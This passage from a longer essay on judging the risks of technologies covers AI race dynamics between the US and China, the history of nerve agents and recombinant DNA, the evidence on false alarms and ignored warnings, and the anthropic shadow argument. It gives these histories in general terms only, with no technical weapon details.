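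Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, also question how real the race is. They compare the reaction to an AI model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with the alarm over Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. The fear of a Soviet lead in missiles faded after American satellites found very few launchers, so knowing more about a rival can reduce alarm. This is consistent with the race model, in which a leader can take full precautions if it knows its lead is large enough. But Americans already have good measurements of Chinese AI, and these haven't reduced the alarm in the same way.

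Trying to lengthen the lead may not help either. Suppose the American lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, which gives a safety level of 0.5. If restrictions on chip exports increase the lead to 0.3 but double enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.375. Nobody can measure enmity between countries this precisely, but a policy that considers only the size of the lead ignores the effect of enmity on safety.

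In late 2026, the American and Chinese governments cooperated and competed at the same time. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Three days later, the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

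US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a broader and vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

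This promise doesn't limit how quickly either government can develop AI, even if both keep it. Bessent said the promise had nothing to do with their competition. The talks produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Miller notes in *The chip war’s next battleground* that they ended without an extension of the trade truce that expires in January. The agreement might make an accidental war less likely and reduce hostility a little, but it leaves both countries with almost the same reasons to race.

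### Why protection is undersupplied

Governments and companies also have weak incentives to pay for protection, even when they aren't racing. The Future of Humanity Institute's 2014 brief explains that protection from a global catastrophe is a global public good, meaning everyone benefits whether or not they helped pay for it.

Suppose a $1 billion system for detecting new diseases would prevent $10 billion of expected damage, spread evenly over the world's population. A country with 4% of the population would get $400 million of the benefit, so it would lose money by paying for the system alone. If 25 countries of that size paid $40 million each, they would all gain, but each would gain more if the others paid and it didn't. For some threats, one country that refuses to cooperate could also undo everyone else's work.

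Sometimes a country benefits enough from a public good to pay for it anyway. The United States saved more by ending routine smallpox vaccination than it had spent on the campaign to eradicate the disease. But smallpox was already well known. People tend to notice a risk after it has caused a disaster, which an unprecedented risk has not yet done. In an ordinary market, a few investors who take such a risk seriously can affect its price, but governments that want to share the cost of a public good must first agree on its value.

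Safety rules also have concentrated costs. A company that must pay for new equipment has a strong reason to lobby against a rule, while each person the rule protects gains only a little and may never notice if it works. Many of the people who would benefit haven't been born yet, so they can't vote, and politicians who face an election within a few years have little reason to spend money on them.

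These are good reasons to expect too little protection, but they don't show how large the shortfall is. They apply to asteroids as well as to technology. They also make geographic reach more dangerous. People can often vote for the officials who regulate a factory that could harm only their town, but most of the people at risk from a technology that could harm the whole world can't vote for the officials who regulate it.

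### From insecticide to nerve agent

If a technology's danger comes mainly from incentives and weak institutions, it may be a mistake to treat that danger as built into the technology. The history of V-agents, which Caitríona McLeish and Brian Balmer tell in Tucker's book, is a strong example.

In the early 1950s, chemists at a subsidiary of the British company ICI discovered an insecticide called Amiton. It worked well against mites, but it was very poisonous to people and passed easily through skin. Those properties attracted Porton Down, the British government's chemical warfare laboratory. Amiton's makers took it off the market in about 1958 because it was too dangerous to use on farms.

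Porton Down found Amiton through a deliberate search. In 1951, officials asked chemical companies to report unusually toxic compounds, and at first they received little of interest. They kept asking, and introduced code numbers to hide which company had supplied each compound. Amiton reached Porton Down by 1953 and became a military agent called VG. British officials told their American and Canadian allies about it in 1954. American scientists then created about 50 related compounds, and in 1957 the US Army chose one of them, VX, for large-scale production.

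Several companies told the government that they weren't looking for such chemicals. One said it normally stopped work on a compound that turned out to be exceptionally poisonous to mammals. If the government hadn't wanted weapons, research on some of these compounds would probably have ended there. The military also did work for industry. According to a government statement in Hansard (1994), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the government's chemical defence site at Nancekuke made Amiton for ICI under contract between 1955 and 1958.

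Moodie's review for the Arms Control Association cites the case as evidence that misuse is never inevitable. That conclusion is right, but the chemical mattered too. Porton Down asked many companies for help and got very few useful leads. Amiton was useful because it was already extremely toxic.

### Judging research by its setting

In *When All Research Is Dual Use*, a 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Sam Weiss Evans describes researchers at an American drug company who had built AI models to predict whether molecules were toxic. Before a security conference, they changed a model to look for more toxic molecules instead of less toxic ones. In under six hours, it produced 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola, but it had never occurred to them that anyone could misuse their models.

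Evans thinks the problem was the setting in which they worked. Nobody had trained or rewarded them for thinking about misuse, and official oversight focused on lists of known pathogens. New threats are most likely to come from research that isn't on any list, because it gets the least attention. Evans therefore wants everyone to treat all research as dual-use, and wants funders to consider security throughout a project. Social scientists and security experts would help review proposals, and students would learn to think about misuse early. iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, already trains about 6,000 students a year this way.

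An official can't tell where to start from the claim that "all research is dual-use." If a university has 2,000 projects and enough experts to examine only 20 of them closely, someone has to choose which ones, and a project on deadly viruses should come before one on medieval poetry. Evans accepts that lists remain essential for known threats. The proposal works better as an addition to them, especially if it encourages researchers to report dangers that no list includes.

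### Characteristics that make misuse easier

The drug company's experience also supports the opposite side of the argument. In the 1950s, Porton Down had to write to companies for years to find new toxic compounds. By 2022, a few people with a suitable model could generate thousands of candidates in an afternoon. They would still have had to make and test the chemicals, so they were a long way from having a weapon. But the model had removed part of the work that McLeish and Balmer describe, and it would do the same for anyone with a copy, whatever institution they worked for.

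VX has also been deadly in very different institutional settings. The Soviet Union and France had learned about V-agents by the late 1950s. Discover's *VX Nerve Agent* recounts that the cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill three people with VX in the 1990s and killed one, and that South Korea has blamed the North Korean government for a more recent killing. The setting still affected the scale of the harm, since the US Army could produce VX in bulk, while Aum Shinrikyo made only small quantities.

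Some characteristics of a technology also limit what even good institutions can do. In the foreword to Tucker's book, the former US official Richard Danzig compares biological and chemical weapons to an evil conjoined twin who shares vital organs with a good one, so nobody can kill the first without killing the second. A government can't ban the chemistry behind nerve agents, for example, without losing pesticides and medicines too. Nuclear weapons don't pose this problem, because a government can lock up plutonium without closing any farms or hospitals.

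A letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* supports a broad view of misuse, but recommends examining the weapons technology first, then the available controls, and then choosing a strategy. This approach avoids having to treat danger as either entirely built into a technology or unrelated to it. Danger is partly built in when a technology reduces the time, skill or money that misuse requires, even though misuse isn't inevitable.

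### What survives a change of setting

Imagining the same technology in a country with different laws, rivals and habits can help separate the risks that come from the technology itself from those that come from the incentives and institutions around it. Most of the characteristics described in earlier sections would partly remain.

| Characteristic | What would stay the same | What could change |
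|---|---|---|
| Power to cause harm | A bomb's energy; a pathogen's ability to spread | Vaccines, shelters and hospitals |
| Number of people who can use it | Need for rare materials or difficult skills | Licences, secrecy and training |
| Unpredictable breakthroughs | What nature makes possible | Whether anyone looks for dangers first |
| Speed of change | Limits set by physics or biology | Funding, adoption and speed of response |
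| Interaction effects | Heat from nuclear fuel after a shutdown | Maintenance, spare time and separation between parts |
| Incentives | Whether a first strike could disarm an enemy | Treaties, taxes and hostility between rivals |

Destructive power depends least on incentives and institutions, since a hydrogen bomb would destroy a city under any government. Ease of use also depends little on them if it comes from cheap materials and simple methods, but much more if it comes from a company's decision to sell to everyone. The pace of development depends mostly on them, since the same laboratory could work faster or slower with a different budget.

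Incentives are harder to classify as technological or institutional, because either kind of change can alter them. Nuclear-armed submarines made a first strike less attractive without any improvement in relations between the superpowers. Two teams racing to build AI could remove much of their incentive to cut corners on safety by merging, even if the technology stayed the same.

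## Whether the factors predict harm

Signs of danger are easy to find in a technology that has already caused a disaster. Someone who knows about Hiroshima can see that nuclear fission in 1939 was powerful, fast-moving and attractive to governments preparing for war. It would have been much harder to identify fission in advance without also raising the alarm about dozens of inventions that turned out to be harmless.

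### What a fair test needs

A fair test of whether a factor predicts harm has to include harmless technologies as well as harmful ones. Suppose that eight out of ten disastrous technologies had developed quickly, but so had 72 out of 90 harmless ones. Speed would look like an excellent warning sign to someone who studied only the disasters, but it would not help predict harm, because the proportion would be 80% in both groups.

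Experts also have to rate a technology before its outcome is known. Experts today know that asbestos causes cancer, so they will probably rate it higher than equally good experts would have in 1890.

The testers must also say in advance what counts as harm and when they will measure it. In 1960, CFCs would have been judged a success because they had replaced refrigerants that poisoned people. By 1990, the judgment would have had to include their damage to the ozone layer. Cars kill more than a million people a year, but they also take patients to hospital, so whether they count as harmful depends on whether the measure includes benefits.

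None of the well-known lists of dangerous characteristics has passed such a test, and apparently nobody has run one. The closest evidence comes from studies of past warnings and from one set of ratings that is now old enough to check.

### Ignored warnings

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) describes 14 hazards that people were slow to control. The editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning appeared and what regulators then did about it. The report dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last type until 1999. It dates the first warning about CFCs to 1974, though it accepts that some people might say scientists missed important clues earlier.

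These cases show that useful warnings can exist for decades before anyone acts on them. They can't show how often warnings are right, because the editors chose only "false negatives", things that governments and others considered harmless until evidence of harm emerged. Victorian factory inspectors and doctors presumably worried about many substances, and the warning about asbestos stands out now because it was correct.

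The European Environment Agency acknowledged that most of the authors had also been closely involved with their subjects. That gave them detailed knowledge, but someone who has spent years on a hazard may be quicker than a neutral reader to call an early warning "credible".

### False alarms

The agency's editors asked industry representatives for cases in which precautions had turned out to be unnecessary, and received no suitable examples. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume of the series, Hansen and Tickner (2013) searched the literature and interviewed experts to find such cases, and collected 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment.

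They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk didn't exist. Only four of the 88 qualified:

- the US government's attempt to vaccinate everyone against swine flu in 1976
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin in the United States from 1977
- American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs in food
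- the US Department of Agriculture's decision in 1971 to have more corn planted, in case a crop disease returned

About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, such as acid rain, which damaged some mountain forests. For another third, the evidence was still unclear. The rest included alarms that had never led to regulation and ones where reducing one risk would have increased another.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings. Their sample can't support this, because they didn't choose the cases at random. Most came from four works, several of them by critics of regulation, so the study mainly tests whether the critics' examples were really false alarms. If a company quietly abandoned a harmless chemical after a mistaken warning, probably no one would have listed the case.

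The number of false alarms also depends on the criteria used. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that an earlier paper on the same 88 cases had labelled many uncertain risks as "real". For example, it had treated assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the feared dioxin risks were real. The unresolved cases affect the number even more. If regulators had acted on all of them and every one turned out to be harmless, there would be more than 30 false alarms instead of four.

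Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm suits a study of regulation better than a study of prediction. They exclude the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine. But large studies found no link, so a study of whether warnings predict harm should count the claim as a false alarm. They also include swine flu and the corn disease, which weren't technologies.

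A false alarm isn't necessarily a bad decision either. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus that resembled the one from 1918, and one died. Officials believed no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. The government set aside $135 million for vaccines and vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths. The 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. Ignoring side effects, vaccination that could prevent half of such a loss would have been worth the money if the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. A fair test should therefore treat ratings as probabilities. If experts give each of 100 technologies a 10% chance of causing a disaster, they have done well if about ten of them do.

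### Tucker's ratings since 2010

Jonathan Tucker's ratings of biological and chemical technologies come closest to meeting the requirements. *Double-Edged Innovations* (Tucker 2010), a forerunner of the 2012 book, rated 15 technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out. It rated the overall risk of misuse as high for five, medium for five and low for five.

| High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|
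| Combinatorial chemistry and rapid screening | Bioregulators (substances that control body functions) | Synthetic biology with standard parts |
| Miniature chemical reactors | Peptide synthesis | Gene therapy |
| Synthesis of viral genomes | Protein engineering | Personal genomics |
| DNA shuffling (recombining genes at random) | RNA interference (switching genes off) | Aerosol vaccines |
| Psychoactive drug development | Rational vaccine design | Magnetic stimulation of the brain |

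Nobody seems to have published a systematic check of these ratings. No mass-casualty attack with any of the 15 technologies is publicly known, so by that measure the high-rated ones have been no more harmful than the low-rated ones. This is weak evidence against the ratings, because even if each of the five high-rated technologies had a 1% chance per year of leading to such an attack, there would have been about a 45% chance of no attacks in 16 years.

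Technical developments have given Tucker's views more support. In 2018, Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. That supports the report's view that the obstacles to synthesising viruses would shrink. The AI model that proposed 40,000 probably lethal molecules in 2022 also automated much of the kind of search that made Tucker worry about combinatorial chemistry.

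The high rating for psychoactive drugs looks very accurate if illegal drug dealing counts as misuse, because fentanyl and similar drugs have killed hundreds of thousands of Americans since 2010. But Tucker's contributors were thinking about weapons, and fentanyl dates from around 1960, so the newer methods they were assessing contributed little to it.

The ratings weren't very stable. In 2010, the synthesis of viral genomes scored high on both risk and governability. Two years later, according to the Arms Control Association's review, only miniature chemical reactors scored high on both. The governability of psychoactive drug development rose from low to at least medium. Better information might justify both changes, but two years is a short time for either technology to change much.

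Tucker's team also rated only the technologies it had thought to consider. Its cases don't include AI or the gene-editing method CRISPR, which biologists described in 2012. Many of today's worries about biological weapons involve one or both.

### Four technologies at the time

Another approach is to rate old technologies using only what people knew at the time. The table gives such ratings for nuclear fission in August 1939, when Einstein signed his letter to Roosevelt; CFCs around 1930, when a division of General Motors patented them; and recombinant DNA (the combination of genes from different organisms) in July 1974, when biologists called for a pause in some experiments. It also includes AI in December 2026.

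| Characteristic | Fission, 1939 | CFCs, 1930 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to cause harm | High | Low | High | High |
| Number of people who could use it | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Unpredictable breakthroughs | High | Low | High | High |
| Speed of change | High | Low | High | High |
| Interaction effects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Incentives to cause or risk harm | High | Low | Medium | High |
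| **What happened** | Nuclear weapons | Global damage to the ozone layer | No known disaster | Not yet known |

These ratings are rough, and it's impossible to forget how the first three stories ended.

**Fission.** By August 1939, physicists knew that splitting a uranium atom releases neutrons that might split others. Einstein warned in a letter that one bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. Nobody knew whether such a bomb would work, although research had moved quickly since the discovery of fission eight months earlier. Few people could have built one, because it would need a lot of uranium and heavy industry. Interaction effects get a medium rating because a bomb's danger depended on the means of delivering it, and long-range missiles didn't exist yet. Incentives were strong because Europe was weeks from war.

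The low rating for access has held up well, partly because the materials for nuclear weapons are scarce. Tucker adds that these materials give off radiation that inspectors can detect from a distance.

**CFCs.** In 1930, the chemist Thomas Midgley demonstrated the new refrigerant's safety by inhaling some and using it to blow out a candle. It didn't burn or poison people, unlike the ammonia and sulphur dioxide it replaced. It reacted with almost nothing, so dangerous interactions seemed unlikely. Production had barely begun, the chemistry seemed predictable, and the company's interest in selling fridges seemed to match the public's interest in safer ones. The only medium rating is for access, because manufacturers hoped to put the refrigerant in ordinary homes.

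**Recombinant DNA.** Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall fears that harmless microbes might acquire genes that made them resist antibiotics, produce toxins or cause cancer. Scientists didn't know how cells with foreign genes would behave, and the basic method was only a year old. Interaction effects get a high rating because the method's purpose was to combine genes, and modified bacteria might also mix with bacteria already in people's bodies. A user needed training and a laboratory but no rare materials. Researchers had strong reasons to continue, but governments had recently signed a treaty banning biological weapons.

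AI's five high ratings reflect its potential to help people make biological weapons, the spread of open-weight models, surprises in mathematics, faster progress at Anthropic, and races between companies and between governments. Its rating for interaction effects is medium because the evidence about groups of AI agents is still mostly experimental.

The six characteristics would have flagged fission as dangerous, missed CFCs completely, and flagged recombinant DNA, apparently a false alarm. Three cases are too few to establish an error rate, especially since two are famous partly because their outcomes were surprising. But they do show that AI's ratings are hard to interpret, because those ratings are close to those of both fission, which was used to destroy two cities, and recombinant DNA, which high school students now use in class.

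### How CFCs escaped notice

The stability that made CFCs seem safe also made them dangerous. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so it can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

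Nobody could have worked all of this out in 1930. Even in 1973, after measuring CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, James Lovelock wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard at those levels. Molina and Rowland published their warning a year later.

Klinke and Renn's list might have done better, because it rates persistence, geographic spread and delayed effects separately from the amount of damage. A chemist in 1930 could have seen that a very stable gas would last a long time and that leaking fridges would release it everywhere. That would have been a good reason to check where the gas went, even without a known way for it to cause harm. But persistence is a poor reason to ban a substance. Argon, which manufacturers were already putting in light bulbs, also lasts indefinitely and spreads everywhere, and it is harmless.

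### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists to pause some recombinant DNA experiments until they could assess the dangers. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed it. In February 1975, about 150 scientists, along with lawyers, journalists and officials, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They decided that research should continue under strict rules.

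The US National Institutes of Health published its guidelines in 1976. They prohibited some experiments. For others, they required equipment and laboratories that kept microbes in (physical containment) and the use of microbes that were unlikely to survive outside (biological containment).

MIRI's *New report* (2015) notes that people sometimes cite Asilomar as a success in which scientists identified a danger early and reduced it. The accidents they feared didn't happen, but that could be because the precautions worked or because most of the experiments were never very dangerous.

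The best evidence is the safety record after regulators relaxed the rules. According to Berg and Singer, by 1995 scientists had done millions of experiments without incident, and most experiments were no longer regulated. If the early precautions had been containing a serious danger, accidents should have become more common as regulators lifted them. Biologists also learned that genes move between species in nature, which made the experiments seem less strange. Berg and Singer helped to organise Asilomar, so they had little reason to conclude that the fears raised there were exaggerated, although as biologists they benefited from lighter regulation.

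A million experiments without an accident would suggest, with 95% confidence, that the average risk was below about three in a million. But regulators relaxed the rules first for the experiments that looked safest. This record is therefore weak evidence about the risk of the few most dangerous experiments, where precautions may have mattered a great deal.

Some of the fears came true in other ways. In 2001, Australian researchers accidentally made mousepox far deadlier by inserting a gene into the virus. Tucker notes that another team had published a clue to this result three years earlier in the same journal, so somebody could have predicted it. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union used recombinant DNA to make pathogens deadlier, more stable and more resistant to antibiotics. The early precautions were mainly about accidents, but the Soviet government deliberately created one of the things scientists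 had feared in 1974.

Nobody is known to have used those pathogens in war. Recombinant DNA would therefore appear harmless in a test that counted deaths, but not in one that counted new weapons.

The precautions look reasonable even if most of the danger was imaginary, because the moratorium lasted about seven months and the guidelines became looser as scientists learned more. A permanent ban would have been much harder to defend.

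### When prevention works

If a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, the warning can look mistaken afterwards. Suppose experts identify ten technologies as dangerous, and five of them would cause disasters if nobody acted. Governments act and prevent four. Anyone who looks back will see one disaster among ten warnings and may conclude that the experts were right only 10% of the time, when the true figure was 50%.

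One of the 88 alleged false alarms concerned nitrites, which preserve bacon and other cured meats. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites can form substances that cause cancer. Critics later called this one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times. A ban would have increased the risk of botulism, so in 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead required manufacturers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Hansen and Tickner report that within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon had no confirmable level of the cancer-causing substances. The warning is therefore part of the reason people see no problem with bacon today.

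Researchers can sometimes tell whether a precaution prevented harm or was unnecessary by comparing places that took it with places that didn't. For example, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the drug thalidomide in 1960 because the evidence of its safety was poor. In countries that sold it widely, thousands of babies were born with severe deformities, which showed that her caution was justified.

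Researchers can't test a warning by comparing countries if every country takes the same precautions, or if the harm would affect the whole world. If biologists never create mirror bacteria, for instance, people in 2100 won't be able to tell from the absence of a disaster whether the warning about them was right. They would have to examine the biological arguments.

### The anthropic shadow

The historical record also can't include human extinction, because nobody would survive to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the past look safer than it was.

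Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption during a certain period, and each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone on the planet. About 500 planets have an eruption, and people survive on about 50 of them. People also remain on the 500 planets that had no eruption, so about 550 planets are still inhabited. About 50 of those, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took one in 11 as the true chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

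In general, if *P* is the chance of a catastrophe and *Q* is the chance of surviving one, the proportion of survivors with a catastrophe in their past is:

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

As *Q* gets closer to zero, so does this proportion, however large *P* is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical records should give us no confidence about events that would certainly have killed everyone.

They apply this to the argument that particle accelerators are safe because cosmic rays haven't destroyed the earth or the moon. One imagined accident, a sudden change in the state of empty space, would destroy both and kill everyone, so nobody would be left to observe it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided this problem by using the date the earth formed. If such events were common, most surviving observers should live on planets that formed early, but the earth formed fairly late. From this, they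 calculated that the rate is below one in a billion per year.

The main objection comes from *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024). Thomas accepts that survivors will tend to find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate suggests. But survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, because life is more likely to last on a safe planet. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel out, so the historical record is a reliable guide to the true rate.

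The planets can show why. Add 1,000 calmer ones, each with a 10% chance of an eruption that is just as deadly.

| | Risky planets | Calmer planets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eruptions | 500 | 100 | 5 to 1 |
| Eruptions that people survive | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1 |
| No eruption | 500 | 900 | 5 to 9 |

If people find signs of an old eruption, the odds are 5 to 1 that they live on a risky planet. The odds would be the same if eruptions never killed anyone, because deaths remove 90% of the planets with eruptions from both groups. Thomas adds that a Martian studying Earth's history should draw the same conclusion as someone on Earth, even though only the Martian could have lived to see life on Earth end.

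This reply seems good, but it assumes that people should trust known chances in the ordinary way even when the outcome affects how many people ever exist. Thomas accepts that assumption, and some philosophers reject it. The reply also needs a long record. Someone can be confident that a coin is very unlikely to land heads after 1,000 tosses that all came up tails, but not after two.

For technologies, the short record is a bigger problem than the anthropic shadow. Ćirković and colleagues mostly discuss natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes, and they note that deep history usually provides little evidence about dangers that people create. AI that can help people make biological weapons has hardly any record.
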